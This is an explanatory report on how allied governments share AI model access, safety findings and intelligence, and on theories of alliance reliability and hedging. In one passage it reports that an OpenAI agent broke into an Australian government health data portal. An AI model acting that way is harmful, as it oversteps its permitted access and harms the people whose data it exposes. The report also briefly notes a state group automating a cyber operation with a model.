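# Trust between allied governments and cooperation on AI safety, intelligence and model access

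## What allied governments share about AI, and why it requires trust

In September 2026 the White House asked American AI companies to withhold new models from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models for dangers, until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute got its access back after 17 days, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute can no longer take that access for granted.

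On AI, allied governments share secret intelligence, findings about dangers and defects in AI systems, and access to the models themselves. Each exchange carries risk because a partner may leak what it received, use it for a purpose the giver would have refused, or stop supplying. The other allies depend on the United States far more than on one another, so the main concern is whether doubts about the United States change what its partners share, what they build for themselves, and which joint institutions still work.

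### What changes hands

Intelligence is the oldest of these exchanges. It includes intercepted communications, satellite images, agents' reports and analysts' assessments, and some of it now concerns AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped restricted AI chips reach China. When a case like this involves a company based in another country, that country's intelligence services may well know things about it that US agencies do not.

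Allies both give and receive intelligence. The giver fears leaks first, because an adversary who learns what was in a report can often work out where it came from, and then the agent disappears or the target stops using the intercepted channel. It also fears misuse. Agencies guard against both with originator control, the rule that whoever produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it and how it may be used. No court enforces the rule between states. The receiver, meanwhile, comes to rely on reporting that the other side can reduce or stop.

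Safety findings are a newer kind of shared information. They include test results (such as how much a model can help someone break into a network), descriptions of flaws, and warnings that a system has done something it should not have. Testing institutes share them with developers and each other, and companies supply them when their own staff spot the problem first. Sometimes two governments produce a finding together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, lists a pre-release test that the American and British institutes ran jointly.

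A precise account of a "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards, can be used as instructions until the developer fixes the fault. A government that shares such a finding therefore fears a leak, and may also fear that a partner's hackers will save the flaw for their own operations. The government receiving it mostly fears hearing too late. In September 2026 Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own through software tools, had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Those dates do not show when the Australian government itself found out, but three months is a long wait for any other government that runs a similar portal.

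Model access means permission to use or examine a model, and it comes in levels. The lowest is ordinary use over the internet. Developers give some network defenders early or less restricted versions, and some testers versions with the safeguards off. The highest level is possession of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever holds them can run the model without the developer's consent. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts access by who gets it: governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and cybersecurity professionals who use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. In all of these cases, a company grants the access with its government's approval, or at least without its objection.

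The worst outcome for that company and its government is theft of the weights, since nobody can recall a copied file. A smaller worry is that someone on the ally's side will use a model's hacking ability to break into systems. The receiver's main risk is being cut off, as when the US Commerce Department's directive of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A less obvious risk is that an allied agency shows the supplier its weak points when it runs its own code through a model on American servers.

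Which side bears more risk therefore depends on what is shared. A government that shares intelligence cannot take it back, so it bears most of the risk. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the user bears most of the risk, because the supplier can end access in an afternoon and leave the user with only the results it saved. Model weights are like intelligence in that the giver cannot take them back, which is one reason developers guard them so closely.

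### The bodies involved

The Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, is one of many such arrangements. The "Nine Eyes" and "Fourteen Eyes" groupings include more partners. According to the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, the US intelligence community has eighteen members and deals with dozens of countries.

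That machinery was not designed to examine commercial software, and separate bodies do that work. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British science and technology ministry, which was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It has over 100 technical staff and lists "sharing findings with allies" among its tasks. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and it depends on developers' goodwill.

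Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. NIST's May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

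By November 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An Associated Press story from that month, carried by Head Topics as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, describes a tiny office with no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That ratio is strange, given where the models come from, though the budget somewhat understates the American effort because evaluators from other US agencies may take part in the centre's tests. The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems perform, although NIST lists guidance on handling incidents under its new name.

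The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, with outside experts if it chooses, under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act. RUSI finds that these powers make developers reluctant to give it access, which suggests that UK AISI's lack of power has been part of its appeal to them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has the narrower job of advising member states, helping them coordinate during serious cross-border attacks, and gathering information on software vulnerabilities. It neither spies nor regulates AI models, but its role includes passing on warnings such as one that a model has found a vulnerability in widely used software.

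Sharing access to AI models differs from classic intelligence sharing because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google own their models, whereas the US government owns a report that the CIA passes to its British counterpart. *AI Emerges as New Factor in Western Alliance Strategy* (IANS, 2026) quotes Emanuele Rossi on states that depend on "technological capabilities they often neither develop nor own". An ally that wants access therefore needs the company's consent and, in practice, no objection from Washington, and it can lose either. RUSI observes that the US government can compel a company to provide what it offers voluntarily, and that without a common standard each developer has to bargain with the government alone.

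Companies also hold evidence that governments would once have got from spies. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Governments that wanted the details depended on Anthropic's willingness to share them.

### Trust, reliability and hedging

In these exchanges, trust is one government's estimate of the probability that another will keep to an arrangement when it would gain by breaking it. Two governments that would both suffer from a leak need little trust to share a secret, but they need much more when one could exploit the other's dependence, for example in a trade dispute. The trust required also depends on what is at stake, so a government may send satellite images to an ally but would never give it the name of an agent.

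Reliability is a government's actual record and prospects of keeping its commitments, as distinct from what others believe about it. An ally may keep trusting a partner out of habit after that partner has become unreliable, or lose trust in a reliable one after a week of bad headlines. Officials can check a partner's record, but they have to guess at its prospects.

Hedging is a middle course between carrying on as before and leaving an arrangement. A government stays in but prepares for the arrangement to fail by sharing less, lining up other suppliers or building its own capacity. All of these have drawbacks even if the feared failure never comes, and a government that shares less can lose the intelligence it would have received in return.

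"We don't trust them" can mean at least three different things, though, and they call for different responses.

A government may doubt an ally's **intentions**, fearing that the ally will knowingly use what it receives for purposes the sharing government rejects. According to the Atlantic Council, the head of Dutch military intelligence said publicly in October 2025 that he was concerned the United States might use shared intelligence to violate human rights.

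A government can doubt an ally's **competence** without doubting its goodwill. The ally may leak, it may purge the people who knew how to read the material, or its analysts may shade their conclusions to please their superiors. The Atlantic Council points to reports that US intelligence is losing expertise through early retirements and staff cuts. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story that Head Topics carried, that the White House had recently asked officials at the American AI testing centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that findings will be altered or muted, while others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Although politicised analysis is deliberate, it is included under competence because it gives the ally findings it cannot rely on, however friendly the sender.

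The third doubt is about **continuity**, meaning whether today's policy will survive the next election or even the next week. The standard example is the brief American suspension of intelligence support to Ukraine in March 2025. A government can have this doubt without the others, so it can trust a partner's intentions and still doubt that its policy will last. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, took roughly this position after the September dispute. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he said that the relationship with the United States rested on trust, and also that one must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

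American policy can also shift in the allies' favour, though an ally with a five-year plan cannot rely on that either. Lau and colleagues report that the November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. One Democratic congresswoman, Lori Trahan, wants Australia to have priority access to the most capable American models, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

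Each of these doubts needs a largely different remedy. Written limits on use may restrain a partner that takes its promises seriously, but they will not stop its staff from losing a laptop. Better vetting and smaller distribution lists reduce that risk. None of these measures protects an ally against a change in the supplier's policy, for which it needs a second source or something the supplier cannot take back. A single event may raise more than one doubt, and governments do not always say, or know, which doubt is driving their behaviour.

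### Why the dependence is lopsided

Most frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, are American. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. OpenAI, Google and Meta filled the space between. The runner-up country is China, in other words, which is little comfort to an ally looking for a second friendly supplier. Computing power is more concentrated still: 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American stock at roughly 16 times China's. Britain has no major developer of its own. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American.)

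Washington decides which NATO allies get the models most capable in cyber operations, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access even after the government lifted the June controls, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Allies have things that the United States wants. They collect intelligence, and the Atlantic Council argues that even the American agencies cannot form a full picture of the world alone. They also host bases, such as the joint signals station at Pine Gap in central Australia and Menwith Hill in northern England. More recently, they have contributed skill in testing AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the free software that UK AISI wrote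 for running evaluations. The chips behind American models also depend on allied industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory used alongside them. Allies may also provide sites for data centres. Anthropic is considering Australia, among a handful of countries, as a second location for training its models, according to Head Topics.

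On paper, these assets give the allies respectable leverage, but it is hard to use. Several governments would have to act together, and some of the assets belong to private firms that would lose their best customers. Most of this leverage would also take effect slowly. If the Netherlands stopped shipping new lithography machines, those already installed would keep printing chips, whereas a ministry that lost access to its AI model would notice the same morning. Intelligence collection is the exception, because an ally can withhold a report today without hurting any company's business, and the Americans may never learn that the report existed.

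## How governments judge an ally's reliability and when they start to hedge

A government that depends on a stronger ally has to worry about two opposite risks. The ally may not help as promised, which scholars call abandonment, or it may pull its partner into a conflict the partner wanted to avoid, which they call entrapment. Snyder (1984) built a theory of alliances on these two fears in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* and credited the terms to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum.

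Precautions against losing an ally tend to raise the risk of being drawn into its conflicts, and the reverse is also true. Firm support gives an ally less reason to leave, but the ally may become more aggressive because it can count on that support. Threatening to stay out of a fight can restrain the ally but may alienate it. Snyder adds that a firm commitment tends to close off a state's other options, while a vague one gives the state more bargaining power over its ally.

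Both fears apply when allies share intelligence and AI. Abandonment includes an ally cutting off intelligence or model access. Entrapment includes the misuse that worried the head of Dutch military intelligence, because shared intelligence can involve a government in an ally's operation even if it sends no soldiers. A ministry that only uses an American AI model has much more reason to fear abandonment than entrapment.

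Snyder thought that Cold War conditions kept the fear of abandonment fairly weak. NATO's European members needed American help to defend themselves. The United States did not need their help in the same direct way, but it wanted to contain Soviet power and so had its own reason to stay. Snyder thought this security was a major reason NATO's members could keep quarrelling. His argument is less reassuring for AI, because Washington could want to contain China and still see no reason to give a British ministry the latest model. He also left domestic politics out of his theory to keep it simple, so it is a poor guide to doubts about continuity, which often depend on elections.

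### Trust as a probability with a threshold

Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) comes closer than Snyder's two fears to explaining how much doubt should lead a government to change its policy. It uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to the other side preferring to return cooperation rather than exploit it. A state cooperates if its trust is above a minimum that depends on what it could gain or lose. Kydd also argues that strong states can promote cooperation only if they are relatively trustworthy, so American power alone would not be enough to keep partners sharing.

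An invented example shows how such a threshold works. Suppose a government is deciding how far to build its cyber defences around an ally's AI model. Relying fully on the model is worth 10 if the ally keeps supplying it and −30 if the ally stops. Hedging, by using the model but also paying for a second supplier, is worth 6 if the ally keeps supplying it and −6 if the ally stops. Not using the model is worth 0 either way.

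A government that relies fully on an ally and is let down ends up worse off than if it had never relied on that ally, because it will have let its alternatives decay. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019) makes the same point about military alliances, observing that states often count on an ally's forces to reduce their own military spending, so an unreliable ally may leave them more vulnerable than no ally would.

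If the ally keeps to the arrangement with probability *p*, full reliance is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 30, on average. The hedge is worth 6*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 6, on average.

| Probability that the ally keeps to the arrangement | Full reliance | Hedge | Standing apart | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 4.8 | 0 | Full reliance |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.6 | 0 | Hedge |
| 0.6 | −6 | 1.2 | 0 | Hedge |
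| 0.4 | −14 | −1.2 | 0 | Standing apart |

Full reliance and hedging are equally good at 24/28, or about 0.86. Above that figure, the government should rely fully on its ally, between 0.50 and 0.86 it should hedge, and below 0.50 it should stand apart.

A fall in trust from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore changes the government's policy, even though the ally is still four times as likely to keep the arrangement as to break it. A minister who praises the ally while signing a contract with another supplier may be acting consistently.

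Whether a government hedges also depends on its alternatives. If no hedge existed, the government would rely fully on the ally at any probability above 0.75. Having a hedge available raises that threshold to 0.86, so a government may start hedging because a decent second supplier has appeared, even if it trusts the ally as much as before.

The stakes also matter. If the loss from a failed full reliance were 10 instead of 30, full reliance would be worth 20*p* − 10 and would beat the hedge at every probability above 0.50. Jervis (1978) argued more generally in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that states are more likely to cooperate when they would lose little by being exploited. A government may therefore trust an ally enough to use the ally's model to draft letters, but not to defend its own power grid.

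So far the hedge has cost nothing to set up. If the government must first spend 1.4 on staff and equipment, a new hedge is worth 12*p* − 7.4, and it is now better than full reliance only when *p* is below about 0.81. When *p* is 0.8, the hedge is worth 2.2 and full reliance is worth 2, so the government builds the hedge.

Then the quarrel eases, and trust recovers to 0.84. A government that had never built a hedge would now rely fully on its ally, because full reliance is worth 3.6 and a new hedge only 2.68. But a government that has already built one cannot get its 1.4 back. Keeping the hedge is worth 4.08, more than full reliance, so it keeps hedging until trust rises above 0.86. Two governments with identical views of the same ally can therefore follow different policies because one went through a worse quarrel. Britain's atomic bomb is the best-known hedge to have lasted in this way.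 Britain built it after the United States ended their wartime collaboration and kept it when collaboration resumed.

The size of this effect depends on how long the hedge stays useful. If the building cost of 1.4 were spread over ten rounds of the same choice, it would be only 0.14 a round, and hedging would start just below 0.852, close to the 0.857 at which full reliance returns. The gap between these thresholds is wider when the building cost is large and the government must recover it quickly. The calculation also leaves out the agencies and contractors that depend on the hedge for funding, which will presumably defend it too.

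Canada may be an example of a government that keeps hedging because it has already put money into the hedge. In September 2026 its prime minister, Mark Carney, said he was open to trade negotiations with Washington to end their tariff war but would still diversify Canada's ties, according to *US allies strengthen middle-power ties on fears of longterm isolationism* (Rao, 2026). His government may instead simply expect another tariff war, and Carney's remarks do not settle which explanation is right.

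The example uses one probability for every way the arrangement might fail, including bad intentions, incompetence and a change of government. Kydd's definition is narrower, since it concerns what the other side prefers. Officials seldom write down a number for either. The example shows that small changes in trust can matter a great deal near a threshold and hardly at all elsewhere, but it doesn't establish what a real threshold is.

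### What changes a government's estimate

Scholars disagree about what governments look at when they judge an ally's reliability. The oldest view is that they look at past behaviour, so whether a state stands by one ally or deserts it affects how much its other allies trust it. President Lyndon Johnson defended the Vietnam War partly on these grounds, warning that if the United States were driven out, no nation could have the same confidence in American promises again.

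There is some evidence that leaders who violate agreements are less likely to form new ones. The political scientist Douglas Gibler found this when he studied how pairs of states form alliances, according to *Previous commitments & future promises*. In their 2015 article *Revisiting Reputation*, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo also argue that past actions matter. But they mainly study a state's reputation for resolve, meaning its willingness to risk war, and they note that a reputation for loyalty to allies needs separate study.

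Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) treats a state's current interests and power as the main basis for judging its credibility. A government that takes this approach considers what its ally would gain or lose by helping now and whether it has the means to help, and gives much less weight to what the ally did ten years ago. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, a research summary from IGCC, a University of California institute, lends this some support. It finds that alliance reliability depends on the strategic situation and opportunities to break promises, not on democracy. However, this evidence concerns why allies keep commitments, and their partners may use worse methods to predict whether they will.

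In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argues that when an ally does what a government wanted, the government assumes circumstances forced it to. When the ally does something unwelcome, the government blames its character. An ally therefore can't improve its reputation by being loyal, but may damage it by being disloyal. If Mercer is right, trust is easier to lose than to regain, which gives governments another reason to be slow to drop a hedge, besides what they have already invested in it.

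Henry (2020), in *What Allies Want*, argues that a government watches how its ally treats others to learn whether the ally's interests match its own, and that it may sometimes hope to see disloyalty. He rejects the assumption, shared by reputation theorists and Mercer, that a government wants its ally to be loyal to everyone. Suppose a state has three allies and one of them recklessly starts a war. If the state joins in, an ally that feels threatened by the same enemy will be pleased, but an ally that wanted peace will fear entrapment.

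Henry calls an ally "reliable" to the degree that the two sides agree on which interests matter and how to pursue them. Reliability in this sense differs from keeping commitments, because an ally might honour every promise and still alarm its partners by doing so.

He tests the argument on the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, using government archives. Chinese Nationalist forces, which had retreated to Taiwan, also held Quemoy, Matsu and some other small islands next to the Communist mainland and more than 100 miles from Taiwan. For about seven months, American officials worried that giving up these islands would make the United States look disloyal. But most of its allies wanted it to make the Nationalists withdraw, because they feared a war over the islands far more than a loss of confidence in American loyalty.

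The crisis is a hard test for Henry's theory, since Washington was unusually anxious about its prestige and China was an adversary of the United States and its allies. The archives also let him examine what governments said to each other in private, which he could not have learned from surveys. But this is a single crisis with an obvious danger of escalation, and allies with less to fear from a war might have cared more about loyalty. His later book, *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* (2022), extends the work to five case studies of American alliances in Asia and the Pacific.

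Henry also expects governments to match their response to the risk. A government that fears abandonment might spend more on its own defence or look for new allies. One that fears entrapment might restrict its ally's access to shared intelligence or military facilities, hoping to make the unwanted operation harder. A government that shares less intelligence may therefore be trying to restrain its ally, and does not necessarily expect the ally to leave.

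These accounts disagree about how a future American administration could regain its allies' trust. If trust depends on past behaviour, several years of keeping promises should restore it. Press's account implies that allies will pay more attention to what the United States would gain from another cut-off than to its recent conduct. On Mercer's account, good behaviour will do little to repair the damage. On Henry's account, the answer varies by ally, because Japan may like a policy that alarms Germany.

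Much of the argument is about what a government can learn from how its ally treats others. Allies had less to infer from the June 2026 directive because it affected them directly, but they could still wonder whether it reflected a lasting American interest or one administration's habits.

### How often allies keep their promises in war

Estimates of how often states honour their alliances when war comes range from about one in seven to three in four, mostly because researchers count different things. Two studies from the 1980s measured how often states joined their allies' wars and found rates of 27% and 23%, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a study for Norway's defence research establishment.

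Many alliance treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and many do not require anyone to fight. A state that stays out of a war its treaty did not cover has broken no promise. When Leeds, Long and Mitchell took these specific obligations into account in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), the share of alliances counted as honoured between 1816 and 1945 rose to 74.5%.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extends the count to 2003 and puts the overall rate at 50%, much lower than the earlier result. For defence pacts alone, Storm reports a rate of 41.18%. She also cites a figure of 13.95%, which matches 6 of the 43 cases after 1945. On those counts, states honoured their commitments in 36 of the 59 earlier cases, or 61%, so most of the drop comes from the post-war period.

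The same data imply that the United States has not honoured a single alliance commitment since 1945. Storm finds this hard to reconcile with the survival of most American alliances, and her review of the underlying cases leaves five in which an American defence obligation applied. Three are the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958 and the Bangladesh war of 1971. The other two come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, in which the United States had promised to defend both countries and could not have honoured both promises.

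The coding rules also leave out most of what allies do for each other. A state counts as having helped only if it enters the war and either commits at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths, so weapons, bases and political support do not count. The data cover only wars between states, which excludes the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the only time NATO has invoked its mutual defence clause. American treaties are also often vague. Most of the bilateral ones oblige each side to act against a common danger "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which does not clearly require it to fight.

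Selection bias is a more serious problem. An alliance enters the data only if one of its members is attacked, and attackers may prefer victims whose allies look weak or undecided. Alliances that deter attack never appear, however reliable they are. By Storm's calculation, the method covers 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19% of those active from 1945 to 2003, and it does not cover NATO.

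A newer estimate falls between the earlier ones. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) updated the data, compared several coding rules and concluded that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. It also found lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly in alliances with more than two members, but traced that result to a small number of closely related cases.

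Two-thirds is a reasonable starting estimate for an official who knows nothing else about an ally, but it is of little use for choosing a policy. Officials know much more about their allies, and switching from one defensible set of coding rules to another changes the estimate by far more than the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 that changed policy in the example. Also, none of the cases involves a government cutting off intelligence or withdrawing an AI model, and a government could easily be willing to fight for an ally but careless with that ally's secrets.

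### What polls and survey experiments can show

Polls at least concern the United States as it is now. The broadest recent one, Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026), surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries. In the median country, about 50% called the United States an unreliable partner and 47% a reliable one, according to Axios' *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (2026). Only 32% thought the country considers other countries' interests.

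The overall split is even, but trust has collapsed among some close allies. *Fewer Canadians see U.S. as ‘reliable’ as global confidence in Washington sags* (Lethbridge News Now, 2026) reported that the share of Canadians calling the United States reliable fell from 83% in 2022 to 35% in 2026. A separate Public First poll for Politico found that 57% of Canadians and half of Germans considered the United States an unreliable ally, according to *Trust fading* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). In France, twice as many people called it unreliable as reliable.

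Public opinion can also change quickly. Poushter, Lippert and Hernandez Ramones (2025), reporting on parallel surveys in the United States and Germany, found that Germans had reversed their view of the relationship within a year. Americans still considered it good, though fewer did than before. An administration that judges an alliance by public opinion at home could easily miss a change in the allied country.

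The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, surveyed 19,481 people in 15 European countries in May 2026. Only 11% called the United States an ally, down from 22% in November 2024, but half called it a "necessary partner", according to CBS News' *Just 1 in 10 Europeans now view the U.S. as an ally*. Majorities in every country lacked confidence that it would come to their aid if they were attacked, and most respondents wanted their governments to buy more European weapons. These answers resemble a hedge, since people expect to keep dealing with the United States but want insurance against it.

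Respondents also thought relations would probably improve after Donald Trump leaves office. This suggests that many of them blame him more than a permanent American character, which fits poorly with Mercer's theory. They may still want to keep the insurance after he leaves.

These percentages measure how many people call an ally reliable, not the value they would give *p*. If 35% of Canadians call the United States reliable, Canadians may still put the chance of its keeping an agreement higher or lower than 35%. Suppose everyone in a country calls an ally reliable only if they think that chance is above 0.85. If they all lower their estimate from 0.9 to 0.8, the share who call it reliable falls from 100% to zero. Real people have different standards, so real polls move less abruptly, but a modest change in what people expect could still cause a large swing in the results.

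Respondents are also judging the United States in general, while an official is usually judging one arrangement. A Canadian signals officer may have worked with the same American colleagues for fifteen years and have no complaint about them. Both polls were also taken before the June directive and the September dispute over British testing. Pew finished its interviews on 13 May 2026, and the European survey took place that month.

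Polls affect officials' decisions through politics. When voters distrust the foreign supplier, ministers will find it easier to get money for a domestic alternative and harder to defend closer ties with Washington. In the terms of the example, public distrust can change the cost of hedging even if the government's estimate of *p* stays the same.

Survey experiments can separate causes that ordinary polls mix together, because researchers randomly vary details of a story and compare the answers. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes one that covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Respondents read about an invasion of an unnamed country and rated their support for sending troops on a five-point scale. The researchers used sixteen versions of the story, varying whether the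 victim was an ally, whether it was a democracy, whether the respondent's own country had much at stake and whether intervening would be costly.

The study offers evidence that a formal alliance shapes public support for intervention. This matters for reliability because a leader who breaks a promise may face angry voters. The study does not test reputation, because nobody in the story had a record of keeping or breaking earlier promises. It also offers little evidence about AI access, where a cut-off may be technical and few voters would notice it.

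Leppo's doctoral dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, examines how an ally's reliability influences the precision of a treaty's wording and the depth of joint military institutions. It includes work on South Korean citizens' desire for less military integration, but this may not apply to the officials who draft treaties, since they have lawyers and years to bargain.

Governments are arguably reacting less than their voters. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* points out that doubts about American reliability long predate Trump's second term, and that Joe Biden withdrew from Afghanistan without consulting partners who had fought there. Many observers predicted that hedging would generally increase, but the article argues that America's core allies are not hedging. This is consistent with Henry's theory, since Australia and Japan may still share enough interests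 with the United States to keep relying on it. It also fits the threshold example, in which a government can lose a good deal of trust before building anything becomes worthwhile. A government that has built nothing may also have begun to share less, which takes almost no effort to set up and is much harder for outsiders to see.

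## How partners withhold intelligence from an ally they doubt

A partner can share less intelligence without saying so. It can decline to write a report, leave an ally off the list of readers, or remove the paragraph that made the report useful. To the ally, each of these looks much like the partner having nothing to send.

### From an intercepted email to its last reader

In a hypothetical case that follows the usual steps, a European service is reading the emails of a company that smuggles restricted AI chips. The service chose this target itself, and its allies probably don't know its full list of targets. If only the Americans care about the chips, the service can move its two linguists to other work. It then produces no report, so it never has to refuse to share one.

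If the linguists stay, an officer turns the emails into a report and marks how secret it is and who may read it. American agencies write NOFORN on reports that no foreigner may see, and REL TO, followed by a list of countries, on reports that those countries may see. ORCON, short for "originator controlled", means that a recipient must ask the agency that produced the report before passing it on. An officer who doubts an ally can leave that country off the list without notifying it.

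Next, the service decides what the ally will receive. Services usually "sanitise" a report first, removing details that would reveal the source or disguising how they collected the information. Gioe, a former CIA officer who now studies intelligence, writes in *The Shallow State* that every service does this, and that the amount it removes depends on how far it trusts the recipient's discretion. He adds that heavily sanitised reports are less useful, partly because the recipient can hardly check them. In the invented case, the sanitised report might say that a company in the region is moving restricted chips, but omit the bank account that would let investigators prove it. Sanitising is the most convenient step for a service that wants to share less without a quarrel, because protecting a source is a respectable reason for removing almost anything.

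The service can also attach caveats, which are conditions on use. It might allow the report as background but not as evidence in court, or forbid anyone to use it for choosing targets to attack. A standard caveat, the third-party rule, bars the recipient from giving the intelligence to another country, even an ally, without explicit permission from the country that supplied it. If Washington wants to show the chip report to Japan, it has to ask the European service, which can refuse.

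Originator control covers all of these decisions, including those about readers and purposes that nobody anticipated when the report went out. Its weakness is that the originator depends on the recipient to ask permission.

Leaving out a caveat can do great harm. In 2002 American authorities sent Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian public inquiry found in 2006 that Canada's federal police had given American agencies information about him, some of it wrong, without the written caveats that police policy required. The inquiry thought the Americans had very likely relied on this information, though nobody can know whether a caveat would have stopped them from sending him to Syria.

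Once a report enters the American system, the service that wrote it can see little of what happens to it. An analyst may merge it with other reports, or an official may mention it in a meeting, and the service may learn of a breach only from a newspaper. Gioe recalls two breaches from 2017. President Trump reportedly told Russia's foreign minister and ambassador about intelligence that Israel had supplied, and someone in his administration leaked details of the Manchester Arena bombing that Britain had shared. British police stopped sending the Americans information about the bombing, but resumed within about a day, after receiving new assurances.

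A partner that doubts an ally but wants to avoid a row will act early in the process, when it can drop a target, shorten a list of readers or cut a paragraph without the ally noticing. The ally will see a caveat, because it has to read one to obey it.

How easily a partner can withhold intelligence also depends on how it was collected. Officers handle agents' reports and written assessments one at a time, so these are easy to trim. Signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, is harder to trim because the Five Eyes countries have linked so much of their equipment. Gioe tells of a British signals base where nobody knew what a certain switch did. Staff turned it off, and 20 minutes later the US National Security Agency (NSA) called to ask whether its system had a fault. The Five Eyes' founding agreement of 1946 also made unrestricted exchange the default, and neither side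 could exclude an area of work without the other's consent.

People outside the intelligence services see far less than the NSA does. The Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* notes that foreign agencies with ties to US intelligence have often escaped congressional oversight. In November 2025, Himes and Castro (2025), two senior Democrats on the House intelligence committee, wrote to the director of national intelligence to ask whether reports of reduced sharing by Britain, Colombia and the Netherlands were accurate. Their committee oversees the intelligence agencies, but the two were relying on press reports and a social media post.

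### Why sharing works at all

Allies can easily hide that they are withholding intelligence, so it is a little odd that they share as much as they do. Walsh (2007) starts from this puzzle in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*. He uses "defection" to mean breaking a sharing agreement, either by passing intelligence to outsiders or by sending material that is incomplete, slanted or invented. In many fields, states discourage cheating by making it visible, so that a cheat's reputation suffers. But a government often can't tell whether an intelligence partner has cheated, and even if it can, it may be unable to say so publicly without revealing its own secrets.

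Walsh argues that governments often use hierarchy to deal with the risk that intelligence partners will cheat. A dominant state makes most of the important decisions and directly oversees some of its partners' collection and analysis, which helps it notice cheating. In return, the partners get intelligence, aid or protection, and some assurance that the dominant state won't exploit its position. States should accept such an arrangement when both sides gain from the exchange, cheating would seriously harm the victim, and the oversight is affordable.

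Walsh tests this on the early Cold War. Historians generally describe British and American intelligence sharing in that period as very open, with the two partners dividing the work. Walsh finds that considerable American control over the British side sustained this openness. Washington had greater fears about West Germany, so it negotiated a stronger hierarchy there.

The story of the switch fits Walsh's account well, but hierarchy mainly lets the stronger partner check on the weaker one. Although Walsh says the West German arrangement put some constraints on the United States, a Dutch officer today has no obvious way to inspect what happens to a Dutch report in Washington. A weaker partner that doubts the stronger one can best protect itself by withholding further reports.

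Specialisation makes such gaps harder to detect. Walsh points out that allies gain more from sharing when each concentrates on different targets, because agents, listening posts and trained analysts are hard to switch to other work. The receiver then has little intelligence of its own on its partner's targets to compare with what the partner sends.

Practitioners tend to talk about trust, but research on intelligence has seldom examined what they mean by it. For his doctoral thesis, *The social ties that bind*, Tuinier (2025) interviewed 47 people with direct experience of intelligence cooperation in the European Union. They came from 15 countries. About half worked for national services and half for the EU's own intelligence bodies, which combine what member states choose to send. The interviews averaged about an hour and a half. Tuinier asked open questions from a list, did not record the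 interviews, and wrote up his notes straight afterwards.

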